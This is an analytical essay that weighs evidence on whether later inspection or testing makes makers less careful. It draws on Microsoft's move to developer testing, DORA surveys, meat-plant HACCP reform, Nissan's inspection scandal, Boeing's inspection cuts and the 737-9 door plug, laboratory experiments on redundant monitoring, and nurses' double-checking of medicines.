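*Don't Call My Baby Ugly*, a post by a manager in Microsoft's internal IT division, tells staff that everyone should now test their own code, reversing the old philosophy that nobody should. The manager expected developers to worry that bugs would slip through. Her main answer was to release each feature to a few users at a time, watch how it behaved and switch it off if it failed. She admitted that customers would probably see some bugs. This arrangement moves part of the testers' work to developers and part to users, and a bug that a user finds has still escaped, however quickly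 the developer fixes it. The post also tells developers that the code belongs to the company and is "not yours to own", which is odd given that they must now answer for it.

Brian Harry, who ran a group making tools for developers, gives the best account of results. In Microsoft (2017) he wrote that his group had merged its development and test organisations two years earlier. The group's tens of thousands of old tests took most of a day to run, and people then spent hours working out which failures were false. Orosz quotes him listing slow feedback and a lack of accountability among developers as drawbacks of the old system. The group replaced the old tests with new ones, mostly small. Harry said the group was starting to see benefits in quality, speed and engineers' satisfaction.

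Harry's group changed both who tested and what kind of tests they ran, so some of the improvement that seems to come from developers regaining ownership of quality may come from restoring quick feedback. Microsoft's *Shift testing left with unit tests* reports that one team runs over 60,000 unit tests in less than six minutes. At a minute per test, a person would need over 1,000 hours. A developer who gets results in six minutes still remembers the code, which is the advantage Shingo saw in quick checks.

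Microsoft could have learned how much each change contributed. According to Orosz, its web teams merged the development and testing jobs before its other teams, so for a time the company had teams of both kinds. Comparing the bugs that users reported before and after each team switched would have been close to a proper test. Neither Harry nor Orosz gives such figures. The merger also made them harder to collect, because the testers had counted the bugs at hand-over.

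### DORA's survey

DORA, a research programme now run by Google, draws on evidence from many companies. According to its guide to test automation, it found better performance where developers are primarily responsible for creating and maintaining the automated tests, and where they can easily fix failures in acceptance tests, which check that the whole program does what users need.

The finding comes from DORA's surveys of software workers, who describe their own team's practices, mostly by rating how much they agree with statements. They also report results such as how often the team releases, how long a change takes to reach users, how often a release causes a failure and how long recovery takes. The researchers then look for practices associated with good results. The guide says developer ownership "drives" performance but does not give the size of the difference.

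A survey of this kind can show an advantage for developer ownership even when ownership has no effect. Suppose 100 teams run websites and 100 make software for customers to install, and that 70 percent of the website teams and 30 percent of the others perform well, regardless of who writes the tests. Suppose also that developers write the tests in 80 of the website teams and 20 of the others. Then 62 of the 100 teams with developer-written tests perform well (56 website teams and 6 others), compared with 38 of the 100 teams without them (14 website teams and 24 others). The gap comes entirely from the mix of teams, so a company that switched to developer-written tests would gain nothing.

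Researchers can correct for the type of product by asking about it, but code quality is harder to correct for. Well-organised code is easy to test, so developers who have it are more likely to write the tests, and their team would also release faster for other reasons. Respondents who are proud of their team may rate both its practices and its results generously. DORA's finding also combines developers writing the tests with failures being easy to fix, so a team may do well because of the easy fixes, whoever wrote the tests.

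DORA's explanation is mostly practical. When another group owns the automated tests, the tests stay broken until that group repairs them, and developers write code that is hard to test because they never have to test it. DORA's guide lists, as one drawback among several, that slow feedback and schedule pressure can lead developers to treat quality as somebody else's problem. The finding is a fair reason to let developers write the tests, but it gives much less support to the idea that separate testers make developers careless.

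### What makers cannot see in their own work

The case for separate testers rests on what developers miss even when they try hard. Ignatchenko (2014), defending testers in *Non-Superfluous People*, gives four reasons why developers miss things. First, two pieces of code may each work alone but fail together. Second, developers want to build things, and looking for ways to break them takes a different frame of mind. Third, a developer who joins two pieces seldom knows both well enough to think of all the cases. Fourth, the author of a piece knows too much about how it should work, so assumes that it does and leaves out the test. Ignatchenko thinks a tester has a clear advantage in all of these except the third.

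In *Bandwagons can squeeze out good ideas*, an episode of his podcast, Marick tells how he wrote a program to record his working hours, with tests for every part. Hendrickson tried it, and within five minutes she had it charging the same time to two tasks at once. His first reaction was that she must have cheated. His tests were probably all correct, but they checked only what he had thought of.

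Suppose new code contains 100 bugs, 20 of which come from the developer misunderstanding what the program should do. The developer's tests catch three-quarters of the other 80 and none of these 20, which leaves 40 bugs. A second, equally good round of self-checking catches 15 more and leaves 25. If a separate tester did the second round instead and caught only 60 percent of bugs, but of both kinds, 16 would remain. Hendrickson wrote in a 2000 article that most bugs come from disagreement over what the software should do. If that is right, the share that developers cannot see may be much larger than one in five.

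Some companies that cut back on testers later faced complaints. Business Insider's *One of Satya Nadella's key changes at Microsoft could be backfiring* relays a report by the website Petri, which blamed Microsoft's new testing system for bugs in the first big update to Windows 10. The main complaint was that Microsoft had moved too fast, and the article describes holding developers accountable for their code as reasonable. The new approach also suits Windows poorly because faulty updates reach machines that Microsoft does not control.

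The Google example is weaker evidence. Bach and Bolton (2019), in *What Could Kill Testing?*, recall that Whittaker told a conference in 2011 that testing was dead. A few weeks later CNN ran an article about a bad week for Google's software, and within months a security flaw turned up in Google Wallet. Bach and Bolton, who teach testing for a living, concede that these failures do not prove Google needed more testers, because hiring or training better programmers might have helped more. Every large software company has such failures, and nobody in this argument compared how often Google had them before and after it changed its approach.

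Companies also drop testers for reasons that have little to do with ownership. In *Who Needs the Testers?* (DevelopSense), Bolton retells a colleague's story about an organisation that ordered its testers to automate everything. Most of them were not good programmers, and their automated checks were shallow and raised false alarms that interrupted the developers. The managers concluded that testing was slowing development, got rid of the testers, and then had to train the developers in the deeper testing the testers used to do.

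### Testers who come second

Developers can still test their own code when a company has separate testers. Ignatchenko, who wants companies to keep testers, says they should ideally receive only code that has passed its unit tests, and should spend their time checking the whole system and finding less obvious ways to break it. DORA's guide also gives testers an important role, working alongside developers throughout. At Bing, Microsoft's search engine, developers took over the automated tests while testers kept trying the product as a user would, according to a 2014 Ars Technica article that Orosz quotes.

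In the example of 100 bugs, the developer's tests or the tester alone would leave 40. Together they leave 16, provided the developer keeps testing. If the developer stops testing when the tester arrives, 40 bugs reach users again, and the company is paying for a tester without reducing that number. If the developer does half as much testing and catches 30 bugs instead of 60, 28 reach users, which is still better than having no tester. More generally, when developers give up their own tests altogether, users are worse off only if the testers catch a smaller share of the bugs than those tests did.

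Developers' tests also make the testers more useful. Hendrickson says in the podcast that the large testing departments of around 2000 spent most of their effort working through written checklists by hand. Once developers test each piece of code, testers find much less with those checklists and have time to explore. She has also seen teams with no testers trust their own tests and ship bugs that stopped customers from paying. She thinks such overconfidence is easier to fix than a complete lack of testing by developers. One of the best projects she worked on had nobody with the title of tester, but she was on the team and spent her time looking for what might go wrong.

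Developers keep writing their own unit tests only as long as somebody insists on it. On Orosz's 2012 team, an argument over unit tests ended with developers writing their own and testers doing the rest of the testing, which he says worked well enough. Nearly a decade after Microsoft retired the testing role, he heard of a Silicon Valley company where developers still had the test team write their unit tests.

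## What happened where inspectors were cut or bypassed, 1996 to 2025

If later inspection makes producers less careful, removing inspectors should restore some of that care and lower the first-pass defect rate. Inspectors had their role reduced or were bypassed in American meat plants after 1996, Nissan's Japanese factories up to 2017 and Boeing's assembly lines from about 2018. None of these changes was designed as a test, and all three were made partly to save money, staff or time.

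### Meat plants and defects that inspectors cannot see

A 1906 law required government inspectors to be present throughout the slaughter and processing of beef and pork. *Is Americas Meat Fit to Eat* describes how they looked for disease and dirt by sight, touch and smell. As government employees, they were even more separate from production than a factory's own inspection department. Their employer, the Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), overhauled the system with a rule called *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996).

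FSIS wrote that its existing programme "relies heavily on FSIS inspectors to detect and correct" sanitation and safety problems. Inspectors approved many production decisions, and a plant could not use new equipment without the agency's approval. This resembles Juran's factories, where production left quality to the inspectors. But FSIS was describing how its own rules divided the work, which does not show that plants would have been cleaner without inspectors.

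The reform mainly targeted bacteria such as Salmonella. FSIS estimated that bacteria on meat and poultry caused as many as 4,000 deaths and 5 million illnesses a year. An inspector cannot see, feel or smell Salmonella, so the catch rate was close to zero, except where there was visible dirt. By the earlier condition, inspection with a catch rate of zero makes the product worse if it reduces the maker's care at all. For example, if 200 chickens in every 1,000 carry Salmonella, and managers who rely on the inspector let this rise to 220, all 20 extra birds reach the shops.

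The new rule made each plant responsible for its own production decisions and replaced inspectors' approval with written procedures and a measurable standard. Every plant had to write down its cleaning procedures and adopt a HACCP plan, which lists where hazards can enter, the steps at which to control them and how staff will monitor those steps. Slaughter plants also had to test regularly for E. coli, a sign of faecal contamination, and meet limits for Salmonella. Inspectors stayed, but had fewer tasks so that they could concentrate on the greatest risks.

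FSIS still monitored whether plants met its standards, but it based its oversight on their HACCP plans, so a plant could limit that oversight by naming fewer control points. The agency's model plan for fully cooked products had seven control points, but some plants named only one or two. Inspectors who noticed gaps sometimes did not act because they were unsure they still had the authority.

The timetable could have produced good evidence about the effect on hygiene. Slaughter plants had to start testing for E. coli in January 1997. The HACCP rules applied to plants with at least 500 employees from January 1998, to most smaller ones a year later and to the smallest from January 2000. Throughout 1998, therefore, all slaughter plants were testing but only the large ones had to follow HACCP. A fall in E. coli at the large plants alone would have suggested that the reform caused it, though the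 effect would have been that of the whole package and not just of the inspectors' smaller role.

Critics and the agency agreed that the rule moved responsibility from government inspectors to the industry, but disagreed about whether that was wise. The dispute sharpened when FSIS began trials in which plant employees sorted the carcasses and fewer federal inspectors worked on the line. The inspectors' union took the agency to court. The trials did not return checking to the person who made the cut. Sorters still checked other people's work, but unlike federal inspectors, they worked for a company that loses money when the line slows down.

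### Borrowed stamps at Nissan

Carmakers must do a final check on every new car sold in Japan, on behalf of the transport ministry. Nissan's rules allowed only certified inspectors to do it, but in September 2017 ministry officials found that other staff were doing some of the checks at a plant in Shonan. According to Nissan's *Report summary of final vehicle inspection issue at plants in Japan* (2017), an outside law firm found the practice at five of the company's six plants. It had become normal at many of them by the 1990s, and at one it may have begun in 1979.

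Trainees did the checks and stamped the forms with certified inspectors' name stamps. Some plants kept a ledger of who had borrowed which stamp, and some foremen bought spare stamps without telling the people whose names were on them. When auditors came, foremen moved the trainees to other work or gave them inspectors' badges to wear. At several plants, the staff running the certification exams handed out the answers with the questions.

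According to Nissan, its staff doubted the rule about who could do the check, though it does not say they thought the check itself was pointless. Many certified inspectors knew that using trainees broke the regulations, but they believed that anyone skilled enough could do the job, and the plants assessed trainees' skill before using them. The official training periods also did not match the work on the line, which made the rules seem unreasonable, and some inspectors felt justified in ignoring them. Nissan attributed this overconfidence to pride in its products.

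The plants were also short of inspectors. Nissan cut staff by the same percentage across each plant and did not allow for the months it takes to train a new inspector. For example, if a plant needed 76 certified inspectors to keep its line moving and had 80, a 10 percent cut would leave 72, and the plant would have to slow the line or put trainees in four posts. Foremen and inspectors hid the trainees instead of telling senior managers about the shortage. Staff knew about the company's whistleblowing system but did not expect it to solve anything.

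Nissan ordered its plants to stop using uncertified staff for inspections, but the practice continued. At Shonan, uncertified staff kept holding and turning the steering wheel while a certified inspector checked the alignment, until a week after the company's president had publicly apologised (The Japan Times, 2017). The staff may not have seen turning a wheel as inspecting. Nissan then had to re-inspect about 34,000 cars built after the supposed fix (Nissan, 2017), on top of the 1.2 million it had already recalled (Gardner Web, *Nissan's Improper Safety Checks Continued into Last Week*).

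Nissan's case is weak evidence on whether removing inspectors restores production workers' care, because somebody still did nearly all the checks and assembly workers still had their work checked afterward. It is better evidence about the inspectors. The ministry occasionally audited their work, and they treated the audits as something to get past, as some factory workers had treated inspection. It would help to know what share of the 1.2 million cars failed when certified inspectors repeated the check. If almost none did, the trainees were probably as good as they believed.

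Nothing official replaced the certified inspector until the scandal broke. Afterwards Nissan fenced off the inspection area so that only certified staff could enter, retrained all of them, planned to train 107 more and slowed the line while they gained experience. By November 2017 it had 536 certified inspectors and needed 380, but the 380 was for the production volume at which the plants restarted, and these totals would not show a shortage at a particular plant.

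Nissan's corrective measures dealt with who was authorized to approve inspections. In 2018 the company had to report another fault in its final inspections, this time improper procedures in sample tests of fuel economy and exhaust emissions (Nissan, 2018).

### Boeing hands the stamp to the mechanic

Boeing's reason for cutting inspection came closest to Deming's argument. Gates (2019) reported in *Boeing revamps quality control* that the company had just over 3,000 quality inspectors around Seattle, who signed off each of the tens of thousands of jobs on an airliner. It planned to cut about 450 inspectors in 2019 and perhaps as many again in 2020, and to drop thousands of checks. Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, the vice president of quality, had come from the car industry and seen Toyota's methods in California. He complained that "everybody is dependent on a second person to come around" and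 said that responsibility would go to the mechanic.

He also said that inspections were "at best 87 percent effective" at finding defects. That is a weak argument for dropping them, because without inspection, mechanics would have to make 87 percent fewer defects for the same number to go undetected. Boeing argued more convincingly that it would drop checks only on jobs that had become reliable. It planned to replace them with sampling, checking one part in every 100 or 1,000, and with tools that prevent or record mistakes. One was a wrench that signals when a nut is tight enough and tracks whether the mechanic has tightened all of them. Another was an electronic ribbon that measured the gaps where a 787's wing joins its body. Inspectors kept checking those gaps on every aircraft until the data showed few defects.

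An internal document that Gates obtained gave managers another reason: mechanics who verify their own work do not have to wait for an inspector.

Boeing's evidence was a chart showing 20 percent fewer defects per aircraft in 2018 than in 2017. Most of the cuts came later, so they can't have caused the drop. The machinists' union, IAM District 751, also thought the figure was false. Several inspectors said managers had pressed them to get defects fixed without writing them up. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft makers, had just confirmed one such complaint. At a Boeing wiring shop, inspectors had accepted bundles of wire that staff later reworked without recording the work. Gonzalez-Beltran called these isolated cases.

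An invented example shows why the chart could not settle the argument. Suppose mechanics leave 100 defects in an aircraft and inspectors catch 87 percent of them.

| Situation | Defects at hand-over | Found | Recorded | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 87 | 87 | 13 |
| Mechanics make 20% fewer defects | 80 | 70 | 70 | 10 |
| Inspectors leave a fifth of their finds off the record | 100 | 87 | 70 | 13 |
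| No inspection, mechanics as in the second row | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| No inspection, mechanics as in the third row | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The second and third rows produce the same chart. Once inspection stops, the record shows no defects, and the company no longer has a count of defects at hand-over. Microsoft also lost this count after it gave up its testers.

One inspector told Gates anonymously that he expected more defects, because experienced mechanics had left and he found the new hires complacent. Gonzalez-Beltran said that mechanics liked the change and felt they had ownership. Both had jobs to protect, and neither offered measurements. The union feared for its members' jobs as well as for safety. It later took its case to the FAA, according to Fortune (2024). IAM reports that Boeing reinstated some of the critical inspections it had cut.

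### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening some airlines use as an emergency exit. Eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, concluded in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) that the four bolts that secure the plug were missing when the plane left the factory.

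The fuselage arrived at Boeing's factory near Seattle from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with the bolts fitted. The NTSB later reconstructed what happened there in September 2023.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1 | Boeing staff find five faulty rivets beside the plug |
| September 6 | A mechanic and an inspector working for Spirit record that the rivets are new; Boeing's quality staff note that someone has only painted over them |
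| September 11 | Boeing rejects Spirit's claim that the damage is acceptable |
| September 17 | A note in Boeing's tracking system warns that staff must write a removal record before removing anything |
| September 18 | Somebody opens the plug to reach the rivets and writes no removal record |
| September 19 | Somebody closes the plug without its bolts, on a shift when no door specialist is at work |
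| September 20 | A Boeing inspector signs off the job by checking the computer records, without looking at the aircraft |

Boeing's inspectors caught a false repair record and a bad repair. The lapse that could have killed someone happened when workers opened the door plug to fix the rivets. A removal record lists every step for putting the parts back and requires an inspector to check the result. Nobody wrote one, so nobody inspected the plug after it was closed, and by September 20 wall panels covered it.

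The NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight for its parts removal procedure, and the FAA for not making Boeing fix known problems with that procedure. Neither the NTSB's 35 findings nor its statement of the probable cause mentions the inspection cuts of 2018 and 2019. Boeing still required the inspection that would have found the missing bolts.

An indirect link is possible. Inspectors told Gates in 2019 that in some areas mechanics could already close up part of an aircraft without a final look from an inspector. A final look does not depend on anyone having filled in a form, so it might have found the empty bolt holes. The NTSB's findings don't establish whether Boeing had ever required one at this spot. Boeing did have a checklist for the area, to be completed before the insulation was fitted, that included a search for open holes. The inspector should have repeated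 those checks after the rivet work but signed off without doing so. Here the inspector was relying on the makers' paperwork, the reverse of what Gonzalez-Beltran had complained about.

Handing responsibility to mechanics also assumes that they know the job. Boeing's instructions for removing parts ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases where the rule applied. The company had revised them 11 times in ten years. The one door specialist who usually opened plugs had about 25 years' experience and was on leave. The four others whom investigators interviewed had less than two years on 737 doors, and none had ever opened a plug. Juran held that workers must know what they are supposed to do before they can control their own quality. By that standard, Boeing had not prepared them to take responsibility for this job.

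Boeing cut production after two 737 MAX crashes and again in the pandemic, then hired quickly from 2022, often people who had never worked in manufacturing. One executive estimated that the share of staff with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly half to between 25 and 30 percent in a decade. The loss of experience could have increased defects even if no inspector had left. The NTSB could not judge how much production pressure mattered, because it had interviewed few people and a long work stoppage prevented a wider survey. Most interviewees who mentioned pressure did not think it was undue.

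Nobody admitted to opening or closing the door plug, or to knowing who had. Because the work was not recorded, it was not inspected, and Boeing could not identify who had done it. No one could be held responsible for the defect, however conscientious the workers were.

### What took the inspector's place

At Toyota's plants, workers who checked their own work could also stop the line. Boeing's 2019 plan, as Gates described it, gave mechanics better tools and the right to approve their own work, but it was attractive partly because it would save time. The door-plug aircraft kept moving through the factory for more than two weeks while the rivet work was unfinished, and workers fitted insulation, panels and seats around that spot.

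After the accident Boeing added new controls, including inspections at nine critical points in the build. New door workers must now watch each task, do it with help and then do it ten times under supervision. Boeing and Spirit also designed a device that holds the plug down if the bolts are missing and prevents anyone from fitting the wall panel until the device is engaged. It works like Shingo's contact, which keeps the machine from starting without a nut, and it would have worked on September 19 regardless of who closed the plug or what they knew. The device still needed the FAA's approval in 2025.

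These cases best support the conclusion that a required check can disappear while the inspectors are still employed. At both Nissan and Boeing, forms recorded that a qualified person had approved work that no such person had looked at. The cases do not show that makers become more careful when inspectors are removed. The only figure offered for such a gain is Boeing's 20 percent, which came too early to support the claim and which Boeing's own inspectors disputed. The cases also do not show that the cuts caused harm, since staff shortages, inexperience and schedules could explain most of what went wrong at the two companies.

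If Boeing has reinstated some inspections, it could still run a fair test by comparing jobs that lost their inspector and got one back with similar jobs that never lost one. An outside team could examine a random sample of both, without telling the mechanics which aircraft it will check, and count the defects at hand-over.

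## Experiments on second checks, 2000s to 2023

None of the cases so far compared the same makers with and without a later check while holding everything else constant. Laboratory experiments can come closer. The experimenter plants a known number of defects and tells some participants that a colleague will check the same work, while others believe they are working alone. Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin have run a long series of such experiments.

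The results seem to conflict because the experiments measured different people's effort. The claim that inspection weakens the maker's care is about a person who works first and knows that somebody will check afterwards. Much of the evidence for slackening concerns two people who work side by side, or the person who checks second. A second checker who slackens catches a smaller share of defects, but the first-pass defect rate rises only when the first worker slackens.

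Reduced effort in a group is usually called social loafing. Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, introduced the term after asking male students at Ohio State University to shout as loudly as they could. The students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of shouting, so the researchers could make a student shouting alone believe that others were shouting with him. Students shouted at 82 percent of their solo intensity when they believed they had one companion, and at 74 percent when they believed they had five. In real groups of six, each student's contribution fell to 36 percent, but about half of that loss came from poor coordination. Latane and colleagues suggested several reasons for the rest, including that nobody could tell how much noise each student had made, so students could be neither credited for trying nor blamed for holding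 back.

### Two people watching one machine

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), had 36 people act as control-room operators in a simulated chemical plant. For 48 minutes, each participant ordered supplies, changed coolant and watched an automated system diagnose the state of one reaction chamber after another. To verify a diagnosis, participants had to click on two readings. If they did nothing, the chamber disappeared after five seconds. Some participants worked alone. The experimenters told the others that the person at the next desk was watching the same chambers and that only the team's result would count.

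Participants who worked alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, and those with a partner each checked 85. The gap widened because people alone checked slightly more as the session went on and people in pairs checked slightly less. The two partners together covered 125 diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person checked alone.

Two people who each checked as often as the lone participants, and chose independently which diagnoses to check, would have covered about 137. The second person would have added about 25 checked diagnoses but actually added 13, so sharing the duty removed about half of the benefit. In Cheng's borderline case, where a second checker adds nothing, someone who skips 22 percent of the checks alone would skip 47 percent in a pair, compared with the 41 percent these participants skipped.

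Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) compared people working alone with pairs sharing the same task. Participants in pairs who expected only a team score found 25 percent fewer automation failures than people working alone, and again the two partners together did no better than one person. Those who expected individual feedback after the experiment checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams did better than a single person.

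The feedback would come only after the work was finished, so it could not have taught participants anything while they worked. Expecting it was enough to restore their effort. This also helps distinguish Cheng's free-riding from diffusion of responsibility. If people eased off merely because someone else shared the duty, participants expecting individual feedback should have eased off too, but there was little sign that they did.

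If makers relaxed their self-checks as much as these partners did, the damage would depend on how good the self-checks had been. Suppose 100 parts come out wrong and the maker used to find 60 of them. If the maker now finds a quarter fewer, or 45, the defects handed over rise from 40 to 55. By the earlier condition, users are worse off only if the inspectors catch less than 27 percent of these. A maker who used to find 90 and now finds 67.5 on average hands over 32.5 defects instead of 10. Inspectors then have to catch 69 percent to make up the difference, which ordinary inspectors would only just manage.

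### Checking after somebody else

In many workplaces, the second checker works after the first and can see what the first one found. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to search images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone. Others believed that a robot arm had already inspected each board, and saw red marks where it had supposedly found a defect. The robot inspected nothing, and the researchers had placed the marks themselves. Every defect was marked in the first three-quarters of the session, but five of the 24 defects in the last quarter were not.

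Participants working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and those following the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent about the same time on each board, uncovered about the same area of it, and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the people following the robot went on looking but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a manager could not have detected the drop in attention by recording how long reviewers spent on each board.

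The evidence for this loss is weak. It rests on five defects, and the result (*Z* = −1.83) passes the usual threshold only in a one-sided test. The loss was also small compared with the benefit of the first check. The marks covered 91 of the 96 defects, so participants missed fewer than two on average if they left the correct marks in place. People working alone found about 80 percent of the defects and missed about 19. If the second checkers had been as alert as the people working alone, they would have caught only one more defect.

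Second checkers seem to adjust their effort to the first checker's reliability. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, describes a 1997 experiment in which people reviewed a document that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors if the first reviewer had been highly reliable, but not if the first reviewer had been less reliable. In other experiments, people with an unreliable partner worked harder to compensate.

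People also miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare, even if their motivation doesn't change. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Cancers are rare in screening mammograms, where radiologists find three to five in every 1,000 cases. Airports counter the effect by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, much as Taylor's foreman slipped lots with a known number of bad balls into the inspectors' work.

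When makers become more careful, reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining defects. Suppose defects at hand-over fall from 50 to 25 per 1,000 and the catch rate falls from 80 to 65 percent. Escaped defects then fall only from 10 to about 9 per 1,000. Managers who saw so little gain might wrongly conclude that the makers had not improved.

### The person who works first

In two experiments for the 2024 paper, Cymek measured the first worker as well as the second. A total of 117 people searched images resembling mammograms for the letter E, which they had to tell apart from the letter F. Each person saw 320 images, and one in ten contained an E. The images were blurred until the participant moved a sharpening tool across them, so the software could record how much of each image the participant searched and for how long.

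About a third of the participants worked alone. The others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two. In one experiment, the second inspector could not see the first inspector's marks, and participants knew that only the team's combined result counted. In the other, first inspectors knew that their marks would go to a colleague, and second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from the first inspector. Nobody actually worked in a pair, and Cymek combined the scores afterwards.

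| Measure | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | The two combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks hidden: targets found, out of 9 | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Marks passed on: targets found in the last quarter, out of 9 | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| Marks passed on: seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |
| Marks passed on: false alarms in the session | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

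First inspectors found about a quarter more targets than people working alone. The difference was not statistically significant in either experiment, but it was in the opposite direction to the claim that a second check makes people less careful. Cymek had predicted that first inspectors would make less effort when their marks stayed hidden, but the results did not support this.

Three earlier comparisons that Cymek summarises agree. In one, participants searched ultrasonic images of a copper component for cracks and pores, and those who expected a second inspection found as many flaws as those who did not. The other two come from a pair of 2022 experiments on checking chemical quality. First inspectors did not reduce their checking in either experiment, but second inspectors who saw the ratings of a reliable first inspector reduced theirs substantially.

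Groups of about 20 people are large enough to reliably detect only large differences, so these experiments could have missed a small loss of effort among first inspectors. A large loss is hard to reconcile with scores higher than those of people working alone.

It is not clear why first inspectors kept working hard when partners watching the same machine did not. Those whose marks went to a colleague may have worked harder because the colleague could judge them, but that cannot explain the experiment with hidden marks. Slacking was also easy in the control-room task, where a participant who did nothing saw the next chamber and two other jobs competed for attention. But the first inspectors of chemicals also had competing jobs.

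These participants are an imperfect stand-in for makers. They searched for defects somebody else had planted, so the experiments are better evidence about self-checking than about how carefully people assemble a product. They worked for about an hour with an unfamiliar partner and had no chance to find out how good that partner was. By contrast, Hendrickson's developers stopped testing after they came to trust the testers, and a factory worker has months to learn how much an inspector will catch. Cymek also thinks loafing may be greater in real workplaces, where people feel less observed.

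A better experiment would run for weeks, let the makers see the second checker catching their mistakes, and then vary the number caught. If the makers took less care as the second checker caught more, that would be strong evidence for the claim.

### Nurses who check each other's medicines

Hospitals have used second checks for years, usually on medicines that do the most harm when given wrongly. One nurse, who corresponds to the maker in a factory, prepares the dose, and a second verifies the patient and the drug before anybody gives it.

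According to the review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, second checks range in practice from independent verification to "primed" confirmation, in which the second nurse already knows what answer to expect. A nurse who is asked "five milligrams, is that right?" is more likely to miss a misplaced decimal point than one who calculates the dose from the prescription, but both sign the same form. The review also lists reasons why nurses skip the check, including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low.

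Interviews with nurses support the idea that people lean on the second check. Cymek cites interview studies that warn of reduced responsibility and effort, neglect under time pressure, and deference to authority. Deference is mainly a problem when a junior nurse checks a senior colleague's work. Reduced responsibility could affect either nurse, but only a drop in the first nurse's care would support the claim about makers. Interviews also can't show whether wrong doses became more common as a result.

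*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports 11 omitted doses among 260 prescriptions that nurses had double-checked, and a 30 percent reduction in risk. It also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double checks lead to fewer errors than single checks. Most of the studies in that review did not define independent checking or measure whether nurses did it. A finding of no benefit could therefore mean that independent checks do not work, that the nurses making the first check became careless, or that hardly anyone made an independent check.

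*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian neonatal units, shows how hard such figures are to interpret. It covered how the units checked drug preparation and how many errors they reported.

| Who checked the preparation | Units | Units reporting five or more errors a year |
|---|---|---|
| A second nurse, for all drugs | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Nobody | 24 | 9 (38%) |
| A second nurse or pharmacist, for high-risk drugs only | 35 | 24 (69%) |

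The units that checked only high-risk drugs reported the most errors. If second checks simply prevented errors, the units with none should have reported the most, and if they made the first nurse careless, the units that checked everything should have done badly. Perhaps nurses in the units that checked only high-risk drugs took less care over drugs that the rules treated as safe. It is at least as likely that units with many errors introduced the rule because of them, or that units which single out high-risk drugs also record errors more thoroughly. The survey measured reported errors, and a unit that never checks will miss many of its own.

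A hospital could learn much more by counting the first nurse's errors before the second nurse sees the dose. Pharmacists could count them in a random sample of prepared doses, in wards with and without a second check. They would have to do it discreetly, as was done in Fujian.

### Expecting to answer for the work

Research on accountability gives a reason to expect people to take more care, rather than loaf, when someone will check their work. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that expecting to justify a judgment to others can make people think more carefully and self-critically, but only under certain conditions. People must know before they form the judgment that they will have to justify it. The audience must care about accuracy, know the subject reasonably well, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be interested in how people reach the judgment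 as well as in the result. People must also not know which answer the audience prefers, because they tend to give that answer if they do.

Factory inspection often does not meet the last two conditions. A machinist whose parts go through a go/no-go gauge knows exactly what will pass, and the inspector does not ask how he made them. The developers who wrote a program to recognise its acceptance tests also knew what the audience wanted. A second nurse who independently calculates the dose comes closer to the audience that Lerner and Tetlock describe, especially if the two nurses then compare their calculations.

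FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, a textbook chapter, explains that people are more likely to reduce their effort if they expect nobody to recognise or reward their contribution. A later check can therefore make a maker less careful, by giving them somebody to rely on, or more careful, if nobody had looked at their work before.

The parts example shows when each effect should win. Let *L* be what an escaped defect costs the maker, *C* what a caught defect costs the maker, and *r* the catch rate. A defect then costs the maker

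(1 − *r*)*L* + *rC*

on average. If *C* is smaller than *L*, a better inspector reduces the maker's reason to take care. If *C* is larger than *L*, a better inspector increases it. The example with free repairs was the case where *C* is zero.

A craftsman who sells to his neighbours has a high *L*, because they know whose work has failed. A worker on a long production line may have an *L* of almost zero, because customers complain to the company and nobody can trace the fault to one person. For that worker, an inspector who returns bad parts makes *C* larger than *L*, even if the only penalty is a few minutes of rework and some embarrassment. The same inspector would give the line worker more reason to be careful but the craftsman less.

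The inspector has this effect on the line worker only if the worker knows about the check in advance and the factory can trace a bad part to its maker. If inspectors throw rejects from 20 workers into one bin and a repair crew mends them, *C* is zero for all 20, so they have no more reason to take care than they had without inspectors, and they may feel less guilty about a bad part. If the factory instead marks each part with its maker's number and returns rejects to their makers, the inspectors and perhaps the catch rate are the same, but the workers have a reason to check.

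A hypothetical website pays people ten cents for each photograph they label. Careless workers get 40 percent of the labels wrong and careful ones 10 percent, but being careful takes extra time worth two cents a label. If the company silently corrects wrong labels, careful workers earn no more than careless ones. If it checks every label and refuses to pay for wrong ones, careful workers earn an average of three cents more per label, which is enough to make up for the extra time. If it checks only half the labels, they earn only 1.5 cents more, which is not enough. More checking therefore produces more care here, because workers lose pay only for the errors the company finds.

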